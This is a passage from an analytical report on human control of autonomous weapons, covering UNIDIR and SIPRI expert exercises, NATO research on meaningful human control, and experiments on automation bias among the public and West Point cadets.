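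The published results cover each step separately, so they do not show which combination of controls participants wanted across the whole attack. Participants wanted less human control over the search than over the strike, but it is unclear whether those who relaxed control over the search did so because they had insisted on control later in the attack.

The steps also depend on each other because earlier steps affect what the operator can see later. If the munition finds and tracks carriers by itself, the operator at the target step judges a picture the machine selected. The camera may be so close to the carrier that the bus is outside the frame. The operator formally has full direct control of the legal check, but the quality of that check depends on a step that nobody supervised.

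The longer the gap between the target and engage steps, the more control the engage step needs. An operator may correctly judge at noon that a strike would be lawful, but if the street fills with people before the munition strikes at five past twelve, that judgement is out of date, and someone must be able to repeat it or call off the attack.

### When the radio link fails

Military experts saw several advantages in autonomy: speed, accuracy, more efficient use of resources, and the ability to operate where the enemy blocks communications. They disagreed about the last of these. Some thought a weapon's ability to keep working without a communications link was an important advantage. Others replied that the operator or commander would then not know what the weapon was doing and could not intervene if something went wrong.

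Full direct control, a human in the loop and a human on the loop all require a link to the munition. If that link fails, the munition can either continue the attack off the loop or break it off, and people have to decide in advance which it will do. The two sides disagreed only about which option to choose.

Human control also depends greatly on what the weapon does after losing contact. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a present-day military drone that starts a countdown when it loses its link. If the link has not returned when the time runs out, the drone flies to a preset area and circles there. Later it may return to base or make a controlled crash at a site people chose before the mission. They call the countdown automatic and the flight automated. An autonomous drone could instead choose its own crash site, weighing the distance to people, buildings and obstacles.

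None of these versions attacks anything. A military expert could value autonomy without a communications link because it brings an expensive drone home safely, and still oppose a munition that keeps selecting targets in the town. The report does not distinguish between these two uses when it describes the split.

The legal experts accepted control by approval or veto on the assumption that the operator could always communicate with the weapon in some form. If the operator could not, they wanted technical and military measures to prevent the weapon from doing anything unlawful. For the munition, these might include the shorter flight and narrower target profile that the Stockholm workshop had considered, or an instruction to break off the attack. The published list of facts that varied between UNIDIR's scenarios does not include the state of the radio link, so we cannot tell from the scores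 how many participants would have accepted such measures.

### Can a weapon act outside human control at every step?

Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that systems which perform every step of an attack outside any human control or supervision are "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". They also conclude that systems with some autonomy in selected tasks might be feasible, desirable and permissible, depending on the circumstances and on proper rules throughout the weapon's life. A negotiator who wants a ban could easily quote the first conclusion as the judgment of 198 experts.

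The results do not support that reading. The report states that "consensus did not emerge". Few participants, but apparently some, chose to have no human involvement across the steps. No scenario stood out as one where all degrees of autonomy should be completely prohibited, or completely permitted, at every step. UNIDIR used the scores to start discussions and never meant them as statistically significant data. The report also introduces its conclusions with the words "we might conclude". Another UNIDIR report of 2021, by Spazian and colleagues, cites the exercises for a weaker claim, that such systems are "still, in all likelihood" not feasible, desirable or permissible. Spazian and Anand worked on both reports, so the difference in wording probably reflects caution more than a change of mind.

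The first conclusion is also not limited to any place or circumstance, although the exercise covered only four situations on land in one kind of war. UNIDIR had stressed that arguments about these situations did not transfer to others. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers that limits identified in specific cases can arguably apply across several contexts. But someone has to show that the reasons for a limit in one context, such as a town, also hold in another, such as the open sea, and the UNIDIR report does not attempt this.

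Each of the three parts of the conclusion depends on a separate assumption. "Not technically feasible" has to mean that the system would not work reliably enough, rather than that it could not be built, because the technical experts warned that reckless actors, including armed groups, might put unreliable software into critical roles as soon as they could. "Not militarily desirable" assumes a responsible armed force. The military experts saw no reason for such a force to use a weapon that it does not understand or cannot restrain, but a less careful force might accept the risk to gain an advantage.

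"Not legally permissible" is the most doubtful part. The same report lists as an open question whether IHL allows an artificial agent to make the evaluative decisions and normative judgements that the law requires. If that question is open, the exercise cannot have established that a fully autonomous attack is unlawful in every case. Someone who believes that only people may make these judgements has a good argument for that conclusion, but it is based on an interpretation of the law, not on the participants' choices.

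Even if all three parts are correct, the conclusion covers very few weapons, because it concerns only systems outside human control at *every* step, including the assessment afterwards. Suppose one person directs the munition to the right stretch of road and another later studies the damage, but the munition identifies the carrier, checks the target and strikes without supervision. The conclusion does not cover this weapon, although it is the kind that worries most critics. The draft UN text of December 2025 covers more weapons. As quoted in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), it describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The system does not also have to find the target or assess the damage alone.

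The exercises better support the more modest finding that most participants, given four scenarios and a choice of levels of human control, kept people involved in some form and wanted more involvement where civilians were in greater danger. This would be useful to negotiators because it came from technical, military and legal experts alike, but it does not establish what minimum level of control a rule should require.

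### Which technical assumptions have dated

For the exercise, UNIDIR asked participants to look five to ten years ahead and assume that technology would develop gradually. That period began in 2026, and some of the premises already look outdated.

The technical experts expected artificial intelligence to remain "highly brittle" for the foreseeable future. It would do specific tasks under specific conditions and fail when given a new task or an input slightly different from what its designers had anticipated. General-purpose models now handle text, images and software, so the idea of separate programs for separate tasks is out of date. But unexpected inputs remain a concern. A model that can do many things may still misidentify a carrier under a camouflage net, and in a war the enemy will try to cause such errors.

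Persi Paoli and colleagues also compared weapons with self-driving cars, which industry introduced gradually and classified in six levels of automation. They noted in 2021 that fully autonomous cars were being tested but that none was available to the general public. Passengers in several American and Chinese cities can now order a driverless taxi. This progress is a limited guide to autonomous weapons because, as Persi Paoli and colleagues pointed out, road builders can adapt signs and sensors to help cars, while an enemy will jam a weapon's signals, feed it false ones and disguise the targets.

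The report described the military use of artificial intelligence as "still in its infancy". In 2026, Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote in the scenario compendium that elements of the new technology were already visible in current conflicts. Experience has therefore started to replace some of the guesses of 2021, but the problems that the technical experts raised about data and testing remain. They asked how anyone could certify that a system had trained on all the situations it might meet, whether artificial data could stand in for records of real operations, and how people could control a system that keeps learning in use.

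Software that helps commanders plan attacks can also affect what the four levels mean in practice, though less visibly. UNIDIR left it out because the exercise was about weapons. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) examines these tools and warns that they may reduce proportionality to a calculation and weaken the commander's own reasoning. On the road through the town, an operator may have full direct control of the target step and still rely on a program's estimate that the strike will kill two civilians. UNIDIR's grid would record the same level of control if the operator had watched the street and made the judgement unaided.

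## The NATO workshop and the evidence on human supervision

The legal experts in UNIDIR's exercises thought that an operator who approves or can veto each strike might sometimes provide enough control. They took for granted that the operator can see what the munition has found, judge whether to attack it, and act before it hits. Lawyers mostly ask when the law requires such control, while engineers and psychologists ask whether a person at a screen can exercise it.

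NATO's Science and Technology Organization addressed the engineers' question in a workshop on meaningful human control of AI-based systems. Its themes included design guidelines, engineering methods and metrics, complex organisations and moral responsibility. Someone who tests an operator's station needs a measurable definition of "meaningful", even though diplomats can leave the term undefined for years. For the loitering munition on the road, a tester might measure the share of wrong matches that operators reject, or how often operators can explain afterwards why the munition selected a particular vehicle.

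Van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, and three colleagues have proposed methods of analysis, design and evaluation for putting the principle into practice. For the munition, analysis would mean identifying which decisions in the attack carry moral weight, such as whether to strike beside a bus. Design would mean dividing the work so that a person makes those decisions with the right information. Evaluation would mean putting real operators at the controls and checking whether they make the decisions that way.

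A NATO research group continued the work for four years. NATO released a report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, the group found broad agreement that future battlefields need meaningful human control, but differing views on what that entails in practice. The group also held that control is part of a complex system of people and technology rather than a simple attribute. If that is right, nobody can certify a munition as controllable by inspecting it alone. An operator who controls one munition well when rested may have hardly any control over six of the same model when tired.

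*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by British defence researchers that draws on the group's work, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments as reasons for involving people. These reasons require different things of the operator. Someone who is at the console to keep the munition from crashing may never look at the street below it, so having a person there does not show that anyone is checking whether the strike is lawful.

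The executive summary of a later NATO symposium, NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, contrasts "perceived problems", such as the fear of killer robots, with the real challenges of speed and complexity in modern warfare. These overlap, because a weapon that works faster than its supervisor can follow is in practice unsupervised, which is much of what critics of autonomous weapons fear.

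### How long the operator has

Suppose the operator is on the loop, so the munition strikes unless the operator calls it off. It begins its dive 600 metres from the troop carrier and flies at 60 metres per second, so it will hit in ten seconds. The video reaches the operator one second late, and the order to abort takes another second to reach the munition. In the last two seconds, the munition is too close to turn away. This leaves the operator six seconds to notice a bus pulling up, realise that it has people in it, weigh their safety against the value of destroying one carrier, and press the abort button.

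The figures are invented, but any supervisor faces a similar time limit. Adding a second munition leaves less time for each, because the operator may spend three of the six seconds looking at the other screen.

A human in the loop has no such deadline, since the munition waits for approval. The operator is still under pressure to answer quickly, because the carrier may drive on and the attack fail, but nobody in the bus dies because of the delay.

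Approval and veto also invite different mistakes, though both leave a person formally in control. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong guidance from a machine, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An operator who has to approve strikes is more exposed to errors of commission, such as agreeing when the display wrongly marks a bus as a carrier. An operator with a veto is more exposed to errors of omission, such as failing to intervene because the display gives no warning of civilians.

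In *AI Safety and Automation Bias: The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that automation bias can persist even when other information contradicts the system, and that it reduces the user's ability to control the system meaningfully.

### Five levels, and why approval may not be enough

The scale in Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a paper for the UN expert group, has five levels.

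| Sharkey's level | Who does what | Nearest equivalent in the loop terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Full direct control |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | On the loop |
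| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Off the loop |

The UNIDIR grid would record levels 2 and 3 as the same answer, but Sharkey thinks the difference matters because each level encourages a different kind of thinking. Deliberate reasoning takes time and attention, because people stop to examine the evidence and consider what might be wrong with it. When people reason automatically, they recognise something at a glance. This works well for routine tasks and is often the only option in a hurry.

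Automatic reasoning has weaknesses that matter a great deal in targeting. People who reason this way favour information that fits what they already believe, and they build a coherent story from the available evidence without asking what is missing. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone glances around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. An operator who sees only a tight camera image of the man has a convincing but false explanation of what he is doing.

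At level 3 the operator starts from the program's conclusion that the object is a target and needs a reason to disagree, which takes more effort than agreeing. Sharkey therefore rejects approval without deliberation, even though a person makes the final decision on every strike. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for directing Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became less accurate when it was wrong.

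That experiment was about allocating missiles, so it does not by itself show how people behave when they have to tell a friend from an enemy. A rule based directly on Sharkey's scale would also need an exception for ships under missile attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini use his levels to ask which level the law requires for each use, a question for the treaty talks.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

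The largest experiment on the subject asked members of the public to identify aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented only adults in cities.

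Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the harder rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right.

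Horowitz and Kahn expected a nonlinear relationship between people's knowledge of AI and their reliance on the algorithm, and the results supported this. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little more tended to rely on it too much. This bias levelled off among people with the most background. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

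A half-day introduction to AI could in theory move a military operator from suspicion to overconfidence. The experiment cannot show that a short course would have this effect, because it compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. The upper end of the curve also calls for some caution, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the AI knowledge questions correctly. However, knowledge made up only a fifth of the background index, and the rest measured familiarity and experience.

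Horowitz and Kahn defended using members of the general public as participants by arguing that soldiers would have no special advantage at this task. An experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point gives some reason to doubt that.

### The West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample was not limited to engineers or volunteers with an interest in AI. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

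The researchers began with two opposite predictions. Officers might rely on machines too much, because combat rewards speed and they know their own limits under pressure. Or their training might make them more careful, since they learn about military technology and expect to use it when lives are at stake.

| | Public sample | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
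| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| AI background index, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Correct in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |

The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to distorted judgement and that their trust in the software was better calibrated. The cadets' opinions of AI suggest the same. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, while in the public sample more people agreed, by 27 points. But the cadets were also more excited about AI, so their caution was not a general dislike of it.

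The rates of changed answers include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so they understate how often people gave way when it disagreed. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted a participant about half the time. Members of the public therefore gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements, and cadets in about 28%. Giving way was not always a mistake. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of 1,592 trials. That total includes trials in which the algorithm was right, so people who received wrong advice followed it more than 9% of the time.

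The practice scores complicate the comparison. The public sample scored 52% on a task with two possible answers, barely better than chance, even though these rounds had no time limit and all three features were visible. A person who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice from a system that has supposedly been extensively tested, so some of what looks like automation bias in this group may be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer. The cadets could do the task and had more reason to trust themselves. The best protection against bad advice may therefore be competence at the task rather than knowledge of AI, although the experiment cannot separate the two.

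Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst made surprisingly little difference. Neither group deferred significantly more often to the algorithm, though the difference was significant in the full survey of 9,000. If people defer to a colleague almost as readily as to a machine, adding a second human analyst will not remove the problem.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence. It often would be in the real world, where testing is normally evidence of reliability, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Relying on such descriptions would also make the cadets vulnerable to a supplier that exaggerates how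 well it has tested its software.

The study also cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the surveys are comparable because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but they accept that they cannot definitively prove the effect of training.

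### When crews trusted the machine, and when they did not

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks airborne objects and helps its crew tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems helped cause both accidents. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's established practice of favouring the automated settings by default made the error easier to miss.

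A crew that follows the default is doing what its army has taught it to do. Even a sceptical operator may hesitate to overrule a system when the drills, settings and commanders all favour trusting it, especially if an incoming missile could kill everyone in the battery. Experiments that test operators one by one at a screen would not detect that pressure.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, has killed far more people. It is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification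 and relied on their own wrong judgement.

Telling operators to distrust the machine therefore does not solve the problem. One alternative is to let a weapon fire only when the system and the person both classify the target as hostile. On this account of the *Vincennes*, that rule would have saved the airliner, because the system did not classify it as hostile. It would have saved the Patriot victims only if the crews had reached a different conclusion from their equipment, and automation bias weakens the independent judgement needed to do that.

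### Training, interfaces and time

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that organisations can mitigate automation bias through training, design and procedures. Their 2024 report covers accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and military air defence.

The West Point results on training are encouraging but indirect. A stronger test would randomly assign operators to different courses and measure how often they caught the software's mistakes. It should use the equipment and time limits of real operations, because a cadet with ten seconds to classify a drawing of an aircraft is not under the same strain as a crew that believes it is about to be hit.

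Interface design has somewhat more direct evidence behind it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, and those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A display that puts a red box around a vehicle and adds "troop carrier, 94%" may persuade the operator without giving them a way to check the identification.

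A better display for the munition might first show the vehicle and the surrounding street without a label, prompt the operator to say what they see, and then show the software's label. If the two differed, the operator would have to look again or call off the strike. This would take longer, but the operator would have their own judgement to compare with the software's.

In the aircraft experiments, every participant made an identification before receiving advice, and the survey then reminded them of their answer. An operator at Sharkey's level 3 sees the machine's choice first and is only asked to approve it, so the experiments may underestimate how often such operators would accept a wrong target.

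Better software does not necessarily solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Some invented numbers show how this could matter:

- The munition's software picks a wrong target in 20 of 1,000 cases, and an alert operator catches 80% of these mistakes. Four wrong strikes get through.
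- An improved version picks a wrong target in only 10 of 1,000 cases. The operator, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches 30% of them. Seven wrong strikes get through.

The software's error rate has halved, but the number of wrong strikes has nearly doubled. That number would have fallen if the operator had caught more than 60% of the improved version's mistakes. An army that tests only the software would not know whether wrong strikes had risen or fallen. It could find out by inserting false targets into exercises and recording how many its operators reject.

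Time to deliberate is the simplest remedy but possibly the hardest to secure, because armed forces often buy these systems to go faster. Kahn and colleagues report that with the Maven Smart System, which combines data to help identify targets, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did work comparable to that of a targeting cell of over two thousand in the Iraq war. They write that in the war against Iran, the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders could in principle use the time saved to examine each target more carefully, but the attack on thousands of Iranian targets in a short period suggests that at least part of it went into striking more of them.

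According to early accounts, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generates targeting recommendations, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the decisive human judgement was the earlier choice of that level, because even an operator who checks each name carefully is working from a list that depends on it.

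Nearly 60 countries have endorsed an American-led political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and the UN expert group's draft of May 2025 called on states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The wording sets no standard for success, so a state could claim to comply after giving its operators minimal training. Requiring states to test how operators respond to wrong recommendations, and to publish or at least share the results, would make token compliance harder.

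Even a well-trained operator with a well-designed display needs a connection to the weapon. In its 2024 exercise, SIPRI asked experts what control remains without that connection.

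## The SIPRI exercise of 2024: a munition that attacks vehicles

SIPRI held its exercise in Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024. It had invented two loitering munitions, one that attacks vehicles and one that attacks people, and designed both mainly for communication-denied environments, where the operator cannot communicate with the weapon after launch. Since a clearer display or a faster abort button would not help there, participants had to decide which other controls would be enough, if any.

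According to SIPRI, 25 military lawyers and government policy advisers from six continents attended, along with experts from civil society, universities and the Red Cross. Most participants were specialists in IHL. Bruun, who wrote the report, thanks 22 people by name, including Netta Goussac, a co-author of SIPRI's earlier reports, and Yasmin Afina, who later co-wrote UNIDIR's scenario compendium.

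The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Officials could therefore speak without committing their governments, but readers cannot tell whether those who wanted a ban came from countries that build such weapons. Bruun also uses phrases such as "most" and "about half" instead of giving counts. In a group of 22, "about half" means some 11 people and "more than half" could mean 12.

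### A weapons review, then a mission

By 2024 a growing number of governments favoured a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They differed on what belonged in each tier. One proposal put limits on development in the first tier and limits on use in the second, while another separated "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons. In the version Bruun chose, the first tier prohibits weapons and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second limits how people develop and use all other autonomous weapons.

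The exercise had a phase for each tier. In the first, participants acted as a weapons review board. They read a description of the munition and judged whether its design and intended use were permissible. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of every new weapon, but SIPRI's reviewers could also object on non-legal grounds. On a form, they could call the weapon entirely permissible, permissible with limits, or impermissible, or ask for more information. If they wanted limits or a ban, they marked whether their reasons were legal, ethical, operational, political or something else.

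In the second phase, participants received a mission and chose the control measures it would need. The form grouped these into the same three kinds as in the 2019 workshop: control of the system, control of the environment and human–machine interaction. Participants then had to explain why each measure was necessary, who could carry it out, and how, when and where.

Recording reasons improved on UNIDIR's grid, which did not show whether a lawyer thought the law required direct control or simply preferred it. But the SIPRI report does not include the completed forms, so nobody outside the project can count how many objections were legal and how many ethical.

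### Three versions of one munition

The munition, Alpha-100, closely resembles the one over the road in the earlier example. It can spend up to two hours searching 20 square kilometres for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its top speed is 300 kilometres per hour, so it could cross an area of four kilometres by five in about a minute and pass over the same ground many times.

The munition carries infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software uses fixed rules, written by programmers, to compare an object's shape, heat and height with a library of all the armoured vehicles the enemy is known to use. The software has not been trained on what it must not attack, and it cannot recognise people. The warhead pierces armour and has a blast radius of about three metres.

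SIPRI then changed the weapon twice.

| | Alpha-100 | Variation 1 | Variation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Tanks and other armoured vehicles | Tanks | Also pick-up trucks with a mounted turret |
| Recognition | Rules written by programmers | Machine learning | Machine learning, with added criteria for truck and turret |
| Accuracy in uncluttered test conditions | 85% | 95% | 88% |
| Place | Unpopulated combat zone | Countryside between two villages | Highway between two enemy military sites |
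| Civilians | None seen since the war began | Presence cannot be excluded | None seen since the war began, but they normally use the highway |

(One passage of the report assigns the 88% to variation 1, but the scenario text in its annex gives that figure for variation 2.)

The missions all take place in the same war. State B invaded a border region two months ago, and State A wants to destroy State B's tanks before they advance further. An operator could supervise the munition by radio, but State B can probably jam the signal, so State A plans for losing the link.

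The software in Variation 1 can tell a tank from a bus, and the munition deactivates itself if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of the target. This would protect a bus next to a tank, but not a bus that the software mistakes for a tank.

Variation 1 therefore differs from the original in its software, accuracy, safety feature and surroundings, so a participant's overall verdict on it would not show which difference mattered. Participants discussed some of these differences separately, and Bruun reports the views on machine learning and on civilians individually.

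### Tanks and pick-up trucks

Most participants tolerated the original Alpha-100, even though nobody could stop it after the link failed. Their main reason was that a tank is military by nature and so would usually remain a lawful target for the whole flight. There were also no civilians in the area.

Some participants wanted narrower limits that would reduce the risk of mistakes by allowing attacks only on military objects that are large, stationary and of significant military value. Requiring a stationary target would remove much of the reason for having Alpha-100, since a loitering munition is most useful against moving targets. A few participants objected on ethical grounds to attacks on any vehicle with people inside, which would rule out crewed tanks. They considered it dehumanising for an autonomous weapon to harm people, even indirectly.

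Participants disagreed more sharply about the pick-up trucks in variation 2. Everyone wanted much stricter controls, and more than half would ban autonomous weapons from attacking anything that is a military target only because of its use, location or purpose. Their main concern was that a truck's status can change after launch. Some also doubted that software could reliably tell a turret from a civilian object of a similar shape.

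The ICRC supports such a ban and wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. That would exclude, for example, a hotel that temporarily houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian object is civilian if they are in doubt. SIPRI's scenario does not specify how reliable the software's detection of a turret must be before the munition strikes.

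The other participants replied that a general ban would sometimes prohibit the better option. In their view, whether an attack on a truck is permissible depends on where the truck is, how much its destruction would matter and what weapon the commander would otherwise use. If the alternative is a large bomb dropped on the highway, a munition with a three-metre blast could be safer for anyone nearby. Because the target's status can change, they would limit the area, duration and scale of the attack. Some would never allow such attacks where civilians may be present.

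Variation 2 is unusually easy for opponents of a ban to defend. A turret is visible evidence that the truck has a military use at that moment, whereas a van carrying soldiers may look exactly like one carrying a family. Someone could reasonably accept attacks on armed pick-ups and still reject attacks on vans, hotels and bridges. The fact that more than half the participants opposed the whole category is therefore weak evidence that they would also oppose an exception for vehicles with visible weapons.

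### What 85% accuracy means

Many participants considered 85% accuracy too low in any circumstances. Others said whether it was acceptable depended on the target, the surroundings, the other weapons available and what the munition does when it fails. Some could accept a failure rate of 15% if a failed munition simply hit the ground without doing excessive harm to protected people or objects.

The surroundings affect how many of the munition's identifications are correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, which are not SIPRI's, suppose the search area contains 10 tanks and 90 civilian vehicles of a similar size and shape, and the software classifies 85% of each group correctly. On average, it identifies 8.5 of the tanks but also mistakes 15% of the civilian vehicles, or 13.5, for tanks. So 61% of the vehicles it identifies as tanks are civilian.

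| Accuracy for each group | Civilian vehicles in the area | Tanks identified | Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | Share of identifications that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 61% |
| 95% | 90 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 85% | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |

If the munition meets the vehicles in random order and strikes the first one it identifies as a tank, it has a 61% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, based on the figures in the first row. Machine learning that raised accuracy to 95% would reduce that chance to 32%. If there were no civilian vehicles in the area, the chance would be zero at either level of accuracy.

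Keeping 60 of the 90 civilian vehicles out of the area would prevent as many false identifications as raising the software's accuracy from 85% to 95%. For only about one in ten identifications to be wrong, the army would need either nearly 99% accuracy with all 90 civilian vehicles present, or no more than six civilian vehicles with the original software.

The first row may be too optimistic, because SIPRI's figures give Alpha-100 85% accuracy only in daylight, without rain and on open ground. In cluttered surroundings its accuracy falls to 65%, and a place with 90 civilian vehicles is likely to be cluttered. At that rate the software would mistake 31.5 of the civilian vehicles for tanks and identify only 6.5 of the 10 real tanks.

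An accuracy rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the weapon makes. The calculation assumes that it is equally good at recognising tanks and rejecting civilian vehicles, but SIPRI gives only one figure for both. A munition that misses many tanks but almost never strikes a bus could have the same overall score as one that does the reverse. Some participants asked how Alpha-100 would fail, which is more useful to know than its overall accuracy.

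Even in an area without civilian vehicles, the munition could strike a wreck or one of State A's own tanks. State A also cannot always create such an area, because the enemy may control the roads.

Participants broadly agreed that a weapon with accuracy of 50% or less would probably be indiscriminate in all circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the surroundings can compensate for poor accuracy, because on an empty plain even a munition that misses half the tanks endangers no civilian vehicles. Participants who held both views may have thought that no army could count on an empty plain every time it used the weapon.

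### Software that learned before launch

About half the participants thought machine learning should not be used to recognise targets, even when it raised accuracy from 85% to 95%. They argued that users cannot understand such software well enough to anticipate and control what it will do.

Better average accuracy does not fully resolve that concern. If the programmers' rules define a tank as a wide, low object with a hot engine at the back, a commander can foresee that the munition may mistake a combine harvester for a tank, and avoid using it over farmland at harvest time. With a trained model, the commander may know that it is wrong 5% of the time but not what kinds of objects cause the mistakes. Civilians near the two villages might have many of those objects, and the enemy might identify them before the commander does and exploit them.

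The other half replied that limits on the area and duration of an attack could compensate for that uncertainty. The figures above also support their position. With 90 civilian vehicles nearby, the explainable software makes 13.5 false identifications, three times as many as the trained software's 4.5. A commander who chose the explainable software because its rules were easier to understand would have to justify the additional mistakes.

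Each side's argument depends on how well the tests represent the battlefield. The 95% is strong evidence for State A if it has tested the trained software on farm vehicles from the region, but if the tests used only tanks and buses in open fields, the figure is weak evidence of how the software would treat combine harvesters. The scenario text says that the training covered the difference between military and civilian objects and that testers measured the 95% in controlled and uncluttered surroundings. These details do not settle how representative the tests were.

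Participants came closer to agreeing on a ban on "online learning", in which the software keeps changing after activation, than on any other technical feature. Bruun writes that "most" of them considered it impermissible for recognising targets, then in the next sentence that "everyone seemed to agree".

The ICRC argues for such a ban on practical grounds, because a state must carry out a new legal review whenever learning alters how a weapon selects or attacks targets. No lawyer could carry out those reviews for a munition that changes its own software during a two-hour flight.

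The ban would have little effect on armed forces at present. Bruun notes that in most known military uses of machine learning, developers freeze the software at the end of training, and none of the scenario texts describes a weapon that learns in flight. The near-agreement is useful to negotiators because it could prevent a future weapon, but participants did not have to give up any capability described in the exercise.

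### Civilians who may be nearby

All participants wanted more control once civilians might be present. They disagreed about whether this should rule out autonomous weapons altogether.

The first argument for a ban is that the commander has to judge proportionality without knowing where the munition will strike or who will be there. Costa Rica, Palestine and Pakistan had raised similar concerns in the UN talks. The ICRC adds that in a city the expected harm includes indirect effects, such as those of damaging infrastructure that civilians depend on. It would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

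Some supporters of a ban conceded that an attack near civilians could occasionally be lawful. They still preferred a general prohibition because they thought the overall risk of excessive harm outweighed those few cases. An exception for unusually safe attacks would also tempt commanders who, under pressure, wrongly believed their own attack was safe.

Bruun records that the United States told the UN group in March 2023 that a ban could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". An army defending a town may have to fire at the attackers whatever the rules on autonomy, and an accurate munition with a small warhead could then endanger fewer people than the alternatives. Participants who rejected a ban wanted shorter flights and smaller search areas instead. Some would also allow an attack on a very high-value target, since proportionality permits more expected civilian harm when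 the military advantage is greater.

A target's high value resolves only part of the objection, because it can justify accepting a known risk to civilians but does not help the commander estimate how large the risk is. Losing one more tank would also rarely change a battle, so this exception would probably apply more often to a missile launcher or a command vehicle.

Both sides agreed that users need situational awareness, meaning that they must know the area and be reasonably sure it will not change in important ways after launch. In the scenarios, State A has seen no civilians in the unpopulated combat zone or on the highway since the war began, but civilians normally use the highway and may return to it. A rule requiring that no civilians be present would therefore need to specify how long, and how recently, someone must have watched an area before treating it as empty.

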